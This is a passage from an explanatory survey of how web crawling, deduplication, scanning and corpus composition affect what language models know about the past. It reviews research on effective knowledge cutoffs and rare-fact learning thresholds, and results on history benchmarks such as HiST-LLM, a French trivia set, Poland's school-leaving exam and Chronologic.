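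Sites can also stay online but stop sharing their text. Until July 2024, Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, posted complete copies of its content to the Internet Archive. It then began offering downloads through the individual sites instead. Kandpal and colleagues found that this left no official way to download content from sites that had already closed, such as one for users of Windows phones. The new downloads also lacked many questions found in earlier copies. The researchers had to combine the last official copies with ones volunteers had uploaded.

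Many publishers have restricted crawlers because they object to AI companies using their work without payment. Kandpal and colleagues cite evidence that the number of websites blocking AI crawlers rose sharply in mid-2023. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of the text in C4, and that sites had completely blocked crawlers from 5 percent. The best-maintained sources were the most likely to have restrictions. Cheng and colleagues report that Common Crawl has stopped collecting *New York Times* articles and removed them from recent snapshots.

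Crawlers can ignore terms of service, and rich companies can pay publishers for access, so blocking hurts open corpora and the researchers who depend on them most. It also changes which recent years have good coverage. A corpus made from old snapshots may contain thousands of *Times* articles from 2018, while one made from new snapshots may have only other sites' summaries of the paper's reporting. Victorian newspapers are easier to use because their copyright has expired.

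### Machine-written text

Some good sources have become harder to collect, while the web has gained a lot of text that no person wrote. Thomas and colleagues ran AI-text detection software on FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC. The estimated probability that text was AI-generated was flat until OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and then rose sharply. The frequency of four expressions common in chatbot prose, including "delve" and "rich tapestry", followed the same pattern. Such detectors make mistakes, but those mistakes alone would be unlikely to produce a sudden rise just after ChatGPT came out. People may also have picked up some of these expressions from chatbots, so the phrase counts could overstate the increase in AI-generated text.

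The web corpus C4 already contained some machine-written text in 2019, in the form of machine-translated patents. The original patents were written by people who knew something about the inventions. A chatbot writing an article about a strike in 1853, by contrast, usually draws on its training corpus. The article adds text about the 1850s but no new evidence from the period, and it may repeat the model's mistakes.

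### Old copies and knowledge cutoffs

Later crawls collect old pages again along with new ones, so a model's knowledge can be older than its stated cutoff suggests. Cheng and colleagues define a model's "effective cutoff" for a source as the date of the version that the model matches best. For example, a model with a stated cutoff of 2023 might know the tax rules as they stood in 2022.

To estimate effective cutoffs, the researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every version, removed extreme values, and averaged the results for each month. They took the month with the lowest perplexity as the effective cutoff, since the model predicted those versions best. This method doesn't require access to the training data, but they searched the data of several open models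 to check the results.

The training data for RedPajama, an open model from 2023, included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March of that year, but the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia was in mid-2019. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia text that Cheng and colleagues found in the data came from versions older than 2023, mostly through Common Crawl. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site, but other websites had copied its articles, and the model best matched versions from around January 2020.

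Old versions of an article can build up when a developer combines web crawls from different years. Suppose someone rewrites an article every year from 2019 to 2023, other websites keep copies of each version, and the developer uses one crawl from each year. The 2019 version can appear in all five crawls, the 2020 version in four, and the 2023 version in only one. Deduplication should remove the repeats, but Cheng and colleagues found that it often missed copies that differed only in details such as spacing or citation numbers.

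By contrast, perplexity on *New York Times* articles began to rise in early 2020 for models whose web data ended that year, as expected from their stated cutoffs. Publishers rarely rewrite old news stories, so few versions of each one exist.

The effect moves a model's knowledge back by a few years, so it does little to make up for the shortage of text from earlier centuries, but it can still change what a model knows about those centuries. If historians corrected the Wikipedia article on a nineteenth-century strike in 2022, a model with a stated cutoff of 2023 might still give the account from 2019.

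Developers can reduce the problem. Three of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested were trained on the Pile, a 2020 corpus that includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. All three had an effective cutoff of March 2020. A model trained on a version of the Pile without the extra copies had an earlier effective cutoff. *Olmo 3* describes another approach, which keeps only the most recently crawled page from each group of near-identical ones. This should remove many outdated copies, but a thoroughly rewritten article no longer closely resembles its old version, so both can stay in the corpus.

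## From the amount of text to what a model knows

How often a corpus has to mention a fact before a model learns it depends on the model's size and on how much other text competes for the same parameters.

### Counting documents

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared models' answers to trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in their training data. For example, a document counted as relevant to the question of which city Dante was born in if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25 percent of questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55 percent of those with around 10,000.

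The count is rough. When the researchers read a sample of 300 documents counted as relevant, only 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained some of it. But counting every document that mentions Dante works less well. When a question's two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them didn't predict accuracy. A model could therefore train on thousands of pages about the cotton trade without learning why workers at one mill went on strike.

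People who had the necessary text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that rare facts are not simply harder. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then trained it again without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on those with few, because the first model had also got most of them wrong. This is good evidence that the documents themselves cause the difference in accuracy.

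Switching to another corpus would probably not help much. For each of five corpora, Kandpal and colleagues ranked the trivia questions by number of relevant documents, and the rankings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. Trivia questions mostly concern things many people have heard of, so the rankings may differ more for obscure history.

### Larger models know rarer facts

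*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity, including the founding years of little-known institutions. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of parameter count. Release date made no measurable difference to how much a model of a given size knew, even though newer models reason much better. A model can't work out the year a school opened by reasoning. Li discarded questions that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one got right, which makes accuracy seem to rise with size more consistently than it does.

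Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the effects of size and coverage together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the works were real, relevant and correctly described. For 16 models of known size, the best-fitting formula was

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a score between 0 and 1. With 70 billion parameters, the formula gives a score of 0.46 for a topic with 100,000 works and 0.18 for one with 100. Making the model ten times as large raises the second score to 0.49, slightly above the 0.46 the formula gives for a thousand times as many works.

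That comparison probably understates the value of repeating a fact, because new papers on a topic mostly add new facts. The researchers also had no access to the models' training data, so S is only a stand-in for what the models read. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32 works. The smallest models often made up references. One gave nine references for political science, eight of which were the same 1971 book with different years.

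*MemoReason* (2026) is a partial exception to this pattern. It replaced the names in factual documents with invented ones and measured how much worse models became at answering questions about the text. For one version of Olmo 3, the average frequency of the original names in the training data didn't clearly predict the drop. But the model was given each document, so it relied less on recall, and counts of single names are a weak guide to whether a model has learned how two things are connected.

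### When a source is too small a share

A model can learn almost nothing from a source until that source's share of the training text passes a threshold. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) wrote short biographies of invented people and mixed them into ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing from 320,000 biographies when they made up 10 to 25 percent of its training text. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only when their share passed 30 percent. A model with 410 million parameters, trained with 1.28 million biographies, was still near zero at a 30 percent share but reached 80 percent accuracy at 40 percent. Longer training barely helped. At a 20 percent share, the smaller model still recalled almost none of the biographies after training on each one about 3,000 times.

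Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a bag of limited size. Training favors whatever reduces the model's average prediction error the most for the space it takes up. Suppose the error on web text falls with the model's capacity M as

error = C + A × M^(−α)

where C, A and α are constants. An extra unit of capacity then reduces the error on web text by αA / M^(α+1). If the model used that unit for a fact instead, the saving would be roughly proportional to how often the fact comes up. Storing the fact is worthwhile only if its frequency is above a threshold:

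threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

A larger model has already learned the more useful patterns in web text, so it has room for rarer facts. In an experiment with biographies that appeared at varying frequencies, researchers measured an exponent of 1.152, fairly close to the 1.283 they had predicted from the models' error on web text.

Frequency here means mentions per token of training, which may explain an apparent conflict with *What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026). Lu and Zhang also mixed invented biographies into web text. Their model, with about 42 million parameters, learned most of the facts that appeared 100 times and rarely learned those that appeared eight times or fewer. But they trained it on only a billion tokens, so 100 exposures meant one every 10 million tokens, compared with one every 170 million for the 3,000 exposures in the longer experiment.

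Lu and Zhang also found that rounding numbers to four bits during training, which lowers its cost, can make a model miss rare facts while barely changing its average error, the usual measure of success. A model trained this way had an average error on web text only about 2 percent higher, but it needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to learn a fact. A developer who tracked only the average error could easily miss this.

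An invented example shows how a threshold could keep a model from learning local history. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters can learn a fact only if it appears at least once per billion tokens, and the model trains on 5 trillion tokens. The corpus includes a collection about 1,000 strikes, one of them at the cotton mill in 1853, and mentions the cause of each strike 500 times. Each cause therefore appears once per 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the required frequency.

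| Change | Mentions of each cause | Tokens in training | Tokens per mention | Most tokens per mention at which the model learns | Learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 5 trillion | 10 billion | 1 billion | No |
| Train twice as long on the same mix | 1,000 | 10 trillion | 10 billion | 1 billion | No |
| Use a model eight times as large | 500 | 5 trillion | 10 billion | 11 billion | Yes |
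| Keep 80 of the strikes and give them the whole collection's share | 6,250 | 5 trillion | 0.8 billion | 1 billion | Yes, for those 80 |

The third row uses the measured exponent of 1.152, and 8 to that power is about 11. The fourth row reflects Gu and colleagues' surprising finding that discarding facts at random can improve a model's recall. A model that had recalled almost none of the biographies reached nearly 40 percent accuracy when they kept about 56 percent of them, but accuracy was near zero when they kept 62.5 percent. For a historical collection, someone would have to decide which strikes to drop, a decision like the ones archivists make in appraisal.

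Shorter wording can also raise a fact's frequency. The researchers added one-line summaries, each giving a name, birth date and occupation, to a set of Wikipedia biographies while keeping the set's share of the training text the same. When the summaries together were 30 percent as long as the original text, the model learned 20 times as many facts. A one-line summary would suit the date of a strike much better than the strikers' reasons. Repeating the original text keeps more detail, but *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) warns that heavy repetition eventually leads to overfitting.

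Real corpora are unlikely to have a single sharp threshold, because real facts vary in difficulty and in how writers express them, while the invented biographies all had the same format. If each fact has its own threshold, the average over thousands of facts would be a gradual curve like the one for BLOOM. Gu and colleagues did find signs of thresholds in three families of ordinary models, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a fact appears online. In general, the larger the model, the less popular a subject could be before accuracy dropped below 60 percent. The largest current models presumably have much lower thresholds than the small ones in these experiments, but outsiders can't calculate them without the training data.

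### Modern writing about the past

Most pages in C4 that mention both Dante and Florence are probably from the 2010s, like most of C4, so a model's knowledge of Dante depends heavily on recent writing. Kandpal and colleagues didn't separate documents by writing date, so the exact share of recent writing is unknown.

Wikipedia can show which parts of the past modern writers cover. It is a tiny share of most training corpora but a good guide to the rest. A ranking of trivia questions by number of relevant documents in Wikipedia had correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 with the same rankings for the four larger corpora.

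Samoilenko, Lemmerich and colleagues (2017), in *Analysing Timelines of National Histories across Wikipedia Editions*, studied articles on the history of 193 countries in 30 language editions, along with every article they linked to. They extracted about 17 million mentions of years between 1000 and 2016. Depending on the language, 60 to 80 percent of these were to years since 1800, which make up only 21 percent of the period. Very few were to years before 1500.

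Some of this imbalance is reasonable, since far more people have lived in recent centuries and many of the countries are young. The method also missed phrases such as "the twelfth century", which writers often use when they don't know the exact year. Even so, a model trained on these articles will get much more text about the nineteenth century than the fourteenth.

Countries also differ in which periods get attention. Samoilenko and colleagues looked for decades that came up much more often in a country's history than they would if all countries had the same timeline. European countries had such decades throughout the millennium. In much of Africa they clustered around colonization and independence, and in Australia and New Zealand they began with James Cook's voyages. The Americas had none before Columbus. The study covered 30 languages, all native to Europe, so editions in Arabic or Chinese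 might show a different pattern.

Newer work shows similar gaps. *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* (2025) counts 237,000 Wikipedia biographies of people born between 1100 and 1900 that exist in at least two languages and give an occupation, or about 300 per birth year worldwide. According to *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on gaps in Wikidata, Wikipedia has few articles on women born before the nineteenth century compared with men. The ratio of women to men rises steadily for later births, and one forecast has it reaching parity for people born in 2034. *HistoryBankQA* (2025) describes a database of events taken from Wikipedia in several languages, with the most events coming from English. Its developers warn that their sources favor Western history.

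Adding more languages won't necessarily fill these gaps. Samoilenko and colleagues found that the editions mostly agreed about which years mattered in a country's history. But articles that mention the same years can give different accounts of them. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) finds that the Turkish article about Vlad the Impaler's night attack on an Ottoman camp emphasizes his cruelty, while the Romanian article emphasizes his heroism. Articles often rely on sources from a single national tradition, so even a neutrally worded article can be one-sided. Text in another language may therefore add a new point of view on a well-known event without adding anything about a neglected century.

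### How scanning leads to more modern writing

Digitization can affect a model even if the scanned text never enters its training data, because historians and Wikipedia editors write about what they can find. *Illusionary Order* (Milligan, 2013) counted newspaper citations in Canadian history dissertations from before and after major newspapers went online. In 1998, 67 dissertations cited the *Toronto Star* 74 times. In 2010, when the paper had a searchable online archive, 69 dissertations cited it 753 times.

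The tenfold rise is hard to explain without the online archive, since the number of dissertations hardly changed. A few dissertations that relied heavily on newspapers could account for some of the increase, and students' interests may have changed. Milligan argues that such databases have reshaped Canadian historical scholarship. A newspaper that nobody scanned may have covered the same events, but a student would have to search through microfilm to find out.

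Nagaraj's *Does Copyright Affect Reuse?* has stronger evidence of cause and effect. Google Books digitized *Baseball Digest*, an American magazine whose issues from before 1964 are in the public domain, while later ones are still under copyright. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, Wikipedia's citations to the magazine rose 300 percent after digitization, and articles cited the public-domain issues twice as often as the copyrighted ones. Copyright mainly limited the reuse of images; editors could still read a copyrighted article and put its facts into their own words. The effect was largest on pages about less popular players.

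Together, these studies suggest that scanning a newspaper leads to more modern writing based on it, which a developer may later collect from the web. The collected text may therefore cover that paper's city and its readers' concerns more fully than those of a town whose paper exists only on microfilm. Models could then reinforce the difference. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model reproduced details of highly cited papers more accurately than details of less-cited ones. If students ask models what to read, they will tend to hear about work already well known. Researchers have measured parts of this loop separately, but these studies don't follow a source from the scanner to a model's answers.

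### How models represent years

Researchers have also looked for differences between recent and distant years in the numbers that models compute internally. In Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, the researchers asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. The larger models tended to treat years far from the present as more alike. For most models, the best predictor of their ratings was a distance based on logarithms. For two years i and j on the same side of 2025, it is

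distance = |log |2025 − i| − log |2025 − j||

The distance between two years depends only on the ratio of their gaps from 2025. 1950 and 2000 are 75 and 25 years before 2025, a ratio of 3, while 1600 and 1650 are 425 and 375 years before it, a ratio of 1.13. By this measure, 1950 and 2000 are almost nine times as far apart as 1600 and 1650. Human perception compresses many quantities in a similar way.

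The pattern also appears inside the models. Li and colleagues found a small group of units that responded more strongly to years than to the same digits labelled as numbers. In some of the larger models, these units were least active near the present, and their activity rose roughly with the logarithm of the distance from it. However, the researchers chose 2025 as the reference year instead of estimating it, and another method placed it anywhere from 2010 to 2024, depending on the model. Similarity between the digits of two years also affected the ratings.

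The researchers think the training text contributes to the compression. Three separate embedding models also place distant years close together, and they treat future years as especially similar. Future years have no documented events to distinguish them, and years in a thinly documented century have few. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't count how often each year appears in a training corpus.

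Models do seem to use their internal representation of a year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested this with prompts of the form "In [year], there", which a model must continue with a verb in some tense. Replacing a small part of the model's internal state with the same part from a prompt about a different year could change the tense. This shows that models can distinguish past from future, a much easier task than distinguishing the 1620s from the 1670s. Other studies have focused on recent dates. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) found features in a Llama 2 model that separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the years from 1990 to 2024.

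Compression could lead a model to mix up prices, laws or customs from different decades of the seventeenth century more often than from different decades of the twentieth. This is conjecture, because none of these experiments tested models on historical questions. A model might rate 1600 and 1650 as similar and still date a famous battle correctly, because it learned the date along with the battle. Thin coverage would also cause more mistakes about the seventeenth century, even if a model represented all years evenly. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare a model's accuracy across centuries, using questions whose answers appear equally often in the training text.

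## What tests show models know about the past

On several tests of factual recall, models have done better on old subjects than on recent ones, even though the least text survives from the oldest periods. The better scores are partly due to which questions people choose to ask. Other tests measure whether a model can write and reason as people of a period did, which takes more than knowing facts.

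### Facts about 600 societies

Hauser, Kondor and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, tested seven models on more than 600 past societies. The questions come from about 36,000 entries in the Seshat Global History Databank, which has recorded scholars' knowledge of past societies in a standard form since 2011. Each entry covers one characteristic of one society, such as whether it had writing, over a stated period, mostly between 4000 BCE and 1850 CE. Research assistants coded the entries, mostly from publications in English, and experts have reviewed about 14,000 of them.

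For each characteristic, a model had to choose between "present", "absent", "inferred present" and "inferred absent". The inferred answers are for cases where direct evidence is thin but indirect evidence points one way. Because "present" is correct for 47 percent of the questions, the researchers used balanced accuracy, which gives the four answers equal weight:

balanced accuracy = average, over the four answers, of the share of questions with that answer that the model gets right

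A model that always chose "present" would be right 47 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 25 percent, the same as for random guessing. The seven models' balanced accuracy ranged from 33.6 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, to 46.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page lists their plain accuracy. Two of them scored 44.4 and 38.9 percent, lower than if they had always chosen "present".

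GPT-4-Turbo had scored 95.8 percent on a standard set of high-school world history questions, which also offered four choices. The obscurity of the facts in HiST-LLM seems a more likely explanation for the difference than its unusual answer choices. When the researchers scored only "present" and "absent", GPT-4-Turbo got 60.0 percent, and guessing would have got 50. On a scale where guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100, that is 20, compared with 28 for the four-choice version. No historians took the test, so nobody knows how well an expert on Rome would do on the questions about Java.

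Scores were generally higher for earlier periods. The table shows six of the fifteen periods in the results.

| Period | Questions | Average of seven models | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8000–6000 BCE | 349 | 45.1% | 55.3% |
| 3500–3000 BCE | 464 | 45.0% | 53.5% |
| 1500–1000 BCE | 1,830 | 42.6% | 52.5% |
| 1–500 CE | 3,570 | 40.4% | 45.5% |
| 1000–1500 CE | 7,343 | 38.5% | 43.8% |
| 1500–2000 CE | 6,604 | 35.7% | 38.7% |

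Hauser and colleagues suggest that models handle the limited knowledge scholars have of early societies well, and the complexity of later ones less well. Many answers about early societies are probably also easy to infer. A model can conclude that a farming village of 7000 BCE had no coins or cavalry without any information about that village, but it would need specific information to determine whether a minor kingdom of 1600 had professional judges.

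The earliest scores are also the least reliable. Only 34 questions cover 10,000 to 8000 BCE, and three models scored exactly 33.3 percent on them. A model that always gave the same answer would get that score if only three of the four answer choices were ever correct, so guessing may score above 25 percent in some early periods.

The differences between regions were smaller. The average across the seven models was highest for Latin America (42.1 percent) and lowest for Sub-Saharan Africa (36.5 percent) and Oceania (35.5 percent). Europe, at 38.9 percent, ranked below the middle. The Sub-Saharan questions cover only the inland delta of the Niger and the coast of Ghana, so they are a poor guide to what models know about Ethiopia or Zimbabwe. Results varied widely among the three places in Oceania. Models averaged 40.3 percent on Hawaii, better than on Europe, but 31.1 percent on the Chuuk Islands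 in Micronesia.

The Kapuasi Basin in Borneo had the lowest average of any place, at 29.5 percent. The hills of southern China and the lowland Andes also had some of the lowest averages, although the averages for their regions were much higher. A shortage of written sources could explain most of these results, but not the 34.6 percent for Iceland, which has a large medieval literature.

Nobody appears to have published scores for newer models. The Stanford page lists only the original seven. *Reasoning4Sciences*, a 2026 survey, reports that researchers had not systematically tested reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) on historical tasks. Today's best models would very likely beat 46 percent, since they are far more capable than GPT-4-Turbo and larger models know more rare facts. Whether they have also closed the gap between Hawaii and Chuuk is unknown.

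### Quizzes and school exams

For *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) collected questions from a French website for quiz players. The French part of their benchmark, TriviaRoomQA, has 8,640 questions with four options each. They tested 30 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and took the option each model rated most probable as its answer. Another model labelled each question with the period it was about.

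| Period of the question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Historical (apparently before 1950) | 61% |
| 1950s and 1960s | 56% |
| 1970s and 1980s | 50% |
| 1990s and 2000s | 52% |
| 2010s and 2020s | 49% |
| No particular period | 54% |

Two people checked the period labels on 100 of the questions and found them right 79.5 percent of the time. Random mistakes would tend to shrink the measured differences between periods, so the real advantage of the historical questions may be larger.

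Mosolova and Seddah suggest that encyclopedias and teaching materials repeat older facts many times, while recent questions are often about news and entertainment, which those sources cover less consistently. Their results by subject support this. In the history category, models averaged 75 percent across questions set in the eight decades from the 1950s to the 2020s, slightly higher than the 69 percent for the whole category. For music from the same decades, they averaged only 41 percent. The history category has only 180 questions in total, so a handful of easy ones could account for the 75 percent. Still, the result suggests that models did poorly on the recent questions because many were about singers and celebrities, not because the events were recent.

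The missing facts were mostly available online. When Mosolova and Seddah gave one of the smaller models a web search tool, the model's accuracy on the whole French set rose from 47 to 79 percent. A fact can be easy to find online but too rare in the training text for a model to learn.

The pattern is similar on school exams, though accuracy is much higher. Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Historical Time?*, gave eight commercial models the history papers from Poland's school-leaving exam for 2023 to 2025. The papers contain 112 questions, many with maps, photographs or historical texts, and end with an essay. An experienced examiner checked the marks against the official scheme. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 96.6 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2 percent, while the average student got 44.1 percent.

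Almost all the models did better on world history than on Polish history. The gap was negligible for the top two models and ranged from 2.3 to 10.8 percentage points for the other six. When scores are close to 100 percent, a small gap can mean a large relative difference in error rates. Grok 4, a model from xAI, scored 97.6 percent on world history and 91.7 percent on Polish history, so it lost about three and a half times as large a share of the marks on the Polish questions.

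The models were nearly perfect on antiquity and differed most on the twentieth century, especially communist Poland. Schools and encyclopedias in many countries cover Athens and Rome, but much of the detailed writing about communist Poland is probably in Polish. The number of languages people discuss a subject in may therefore matter more than how long ago it happened.

Some of the hardest questions asked students to put historical documents in chronological order. On one of them, six of the eight models compared what the documents described and ignored who wrote them and when. They confused the date of the events with the date of writing, so they could recognize the sources and still put them in the wrong order.

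The essay marks are a poor measure of historical judgment. On some topics, students were supposed to argue against a given statement, but models often agreed with it. Essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68 marks out of 15, and those that took the right side averaged 14.69. The exam papers and their official answers are also online, so models may have trained on them. Memorization can't fully explain the high marks, though, because the same models failed other questions from the same papers.

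Models show larger weaknesses on harder questions. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on the history of China's imperial examinations, which spans more than 1,300 years, and found that even the strongest struggled with complex research questions. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compared five history benchmarks and found that scores fell sharply when questions were new to the models, covered the whole world instead of mainly the West, or required written answers instead of multiple choice.

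Hutchinson, finished in January 2026 before the release of many current models, concluded that historical reasoning was beyond the best models. The Polish results make that conclusion look too strong. Most of the marks on those exams were for written answers, and the best models got nearly all of them. The Polish study supports the finding about global questions better, since most of the models it tested also had trouble with less widely taught history.

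### Test questions are survivors too

These results don't show that models know more about the Bronze Age than about the 1990s. A question can enter a test only if its answer survived and somebody thought to ask about it. For a distant period, most such questions are about people and events that later writers kept discussing. Each of these appears in many documents, and models are much better at answering questions that have many relevant documents. A quiz writer who watched television in 2005 can ask about a comedian whom almost everyone has since forgotten, but nobody can write a question about the forgotten comedians who must have existed in 1350.

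Suppose that a million events took place in the 1350s and a million in the 1950s, that records survive for far more of the 1950s events, and that a model knows famous events from both decades equally well. The numbers are invented.

| | 1350s | 1950s |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Events with a surviving record | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Famous events among these | 100 | 5,000 |
| Famous events the model knows | 90% | 90% |
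| Other recorded events the model knows | 20% | 20% |
| Quiz questions about famous events | 90% | 50% |
| **Quiz score** | **83%** | **55%** |
| **Share of recorded events the model knows** | **27%** | **23.5%** |
| **Share of all events the model knows** | **0.027%** | **2.35%** |

The model scores much higher on the quiz for the 1350s than for the 1950s. If the questions were a random sample of recorded events, the gap would almost disappear. As a share of everything that happened, its coverage of the 1950s is 87 times its coverage of the 1350s. All three comparisons are correct, but only the last reflects what the archives lost, and nobody can calculate it for a real decade.

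How well models score on Africa can depend heavily on which questions a test asks. In the French quiz, models did better on Africa than on Europe, and Mosolova and Seddah think one reason is that the African questions include well-known topics such as Ancient Egypt. The European questions include some about French cheeses and Belgian beers. In HiST-LLM, which puts Egypt in a different region, Sub-Saharan Africa came second to last. A developer who saw only the quiz results might conclude that a model needed no more African text.

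School exams select events differently, because the curriculum determines what they cover. Polish students learn about many Polish events that people elsewhere seldom discuss, but only the most famous events from the rest of the world. The penalty for Polish history may partly reflect this difference in fame. Students in Kenya or Peru presumably learn about events that are at least as obscure to models, so similar exams there might well show larger penalties.

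Survivorship is a weaker explanation for the HiST-LLM results. The Seshat board chose societies to represent every inhabited continent, not because they were famous, and the test asks the same kinds of questions about all of them. Easy guesses probably explain more of the models' higher scores on early periods. None of the three studies compared accuracy across periods using questions with equal numbers of relevant documents, which would be the most direct way to separate the effect of age from that of fame.

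### Writing as people did in 1914

A model could know every important date in Queen Victoria's life and still be unable to write a convincing letter from the 1880s. The ability to write like someone from the period is hard to test because no living person can supply the right answer, so researchers have to compare models' writing with texts from the time.

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* found that GPT-4o still wrote in a modern style when prompted with examples of prose from 1905 to 1914, while GPT-1914, the small model pretrained only on old books, sounded right for the period. The paper also tested fine-tuning, or further training an existing model, on about 2,000 passages from the period.

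The model that estimated the dates had learned from American texts of 1810 to 2009. To compare its estimates for a model's writing, P, with those for real passages, Q, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M), where D(P ‖ M) = Σ P × log(P / M)

M is the average of P and Q, and the sum runs over all possible dates. The result is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution, and it grows as they overlap less. It was 0.310 for GPT-4o with one example and 0.350 with twenty, compared with 0.006 for GPT-1914 and 0.002 for a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini. By this measure, fine-tuning worked as well as training only on old books.

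A model can match the style of a period but not its ideas, so the researchers also asked people. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently before the First World War. One was an encyclopedia entry on Alsace, which was then part of Germany. Another was about beriberi, a vitamin B1 deficiency that doctors then often blamed on a fungus. The researchers wrote a question for each passage and had modern and fine-tuned models answer it.

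At first, three experts judged whether each answer could plausibly have come from a writer in 1914. They accepted 48 percent of the answers from GPT-4o mini, 64 percent from GPT-4o and 80 percent from the fine-tuned model. But the experts found the task hard and often had to look things up. They agreed with one another 79 percent of the time, compared with about 54 percent expected by chance. They disagreed partly over how ethnocentric an answer had to be to seem plausible for 1914.

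The second test was easier to interpret. New experts saw four unlabelled answers to each question, three from models and one from a real text, and had to pick the real one.

| Source of the answer | Share of times experts picked it as real |
|---|---|
| Text from 1905 to 1914 | 56% |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% |

If the experts couldn't tell the difference, they would have picked each source about 25 percent of the time. They mistook the fine-tuned model's text for the real text fairly often, but picked the real text almost twice as often. The researchers tentatively concluded that reliable simulation might require pretraining on period text. These tests of human judgment don't directly support that conclusion, because they didn't include GPT-1914. That model was much smaller than the others and wrote less coherently, so if it had been included,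 experts might have spotted its answers for reasons unrelated to the period.

### A century of English in 866 questions

Chronologic, the benchmark by Underwood and colleagues, covers English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Its 866 questions come from 187 texts, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. The researchers started with a random sample of Harvard's scanned books and removed well-known authors, whose words a model might have memorized. They then added texts from underrepresented perspectives, such as the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and English-language books from Bombay, Peking and Tokyo.

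To check for memorization, the researchers asked four models to fill in names that nobody could guess from the context, taken from 16 of the books. The models got none right in 240 attempts, so high scores are unlikely to come from memorized answers.

About 41 percent of the questions ask a model to supply a missing phrase or sentence. Another 32 percent ask it to write something, such as a line of dialogue for a character in a novel. The remaining 27 percent test facts, reasoning and whether a model declines to give information that nobody had at the time. Every question specifies a context. One asks what could be affirmed about the fate of the soul after death, and calls for an answer that might have appeared in *The Theosophical Forum* in 1903.

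Context matters because people in the same year disagreed about as much as people do now. When the researchers mixed up the context descriptions they gave GPT-5.4, its score on the writing questions fell from 68.0 to 54.3. The model had evidently been using the descriptions to adapt its answers, not just writing in a generic old-fashioned style.

### Likelihood scores favor old training text

Chronologic has two scoring methods, which rank different models highest. Each question has at least one real answer from the period and three to seven distractors, which may be factually wrong or too modern in style. In the first method, likelihood scoring, the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer and treat the most probable one as its choice, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

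They also calculate a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the truth. A perfect model would score 0. With five options, a model that gave each a probability of one in five would score 0.16:

[(1 − 0.2)² + 4 × (0 − 0.2)²] / 5 = 0.16

The best Brier score was 0.1574, from talkie, a vintage model (one trained only on text from before a chosen date). Spreading probability evenly across the options would score about 0.16, though the exact figure varies with the number of options, so even talkie's probabilities were apparently not much better than an even spread. Underwood and colleagues say that no model is yet good enough at this to be a firm basis for research. The models differed much more clearly in accuracy.

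| Model | Training text | Missing text | Writing | Facts and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie 1930, 13 billion parameters | Before 1931 | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Talkie web, 13 billion parameters | Web | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | Modern | 10.8% | 8.8% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | Modern | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% |
| The same, fine-tuned | Modern, then period text | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% |

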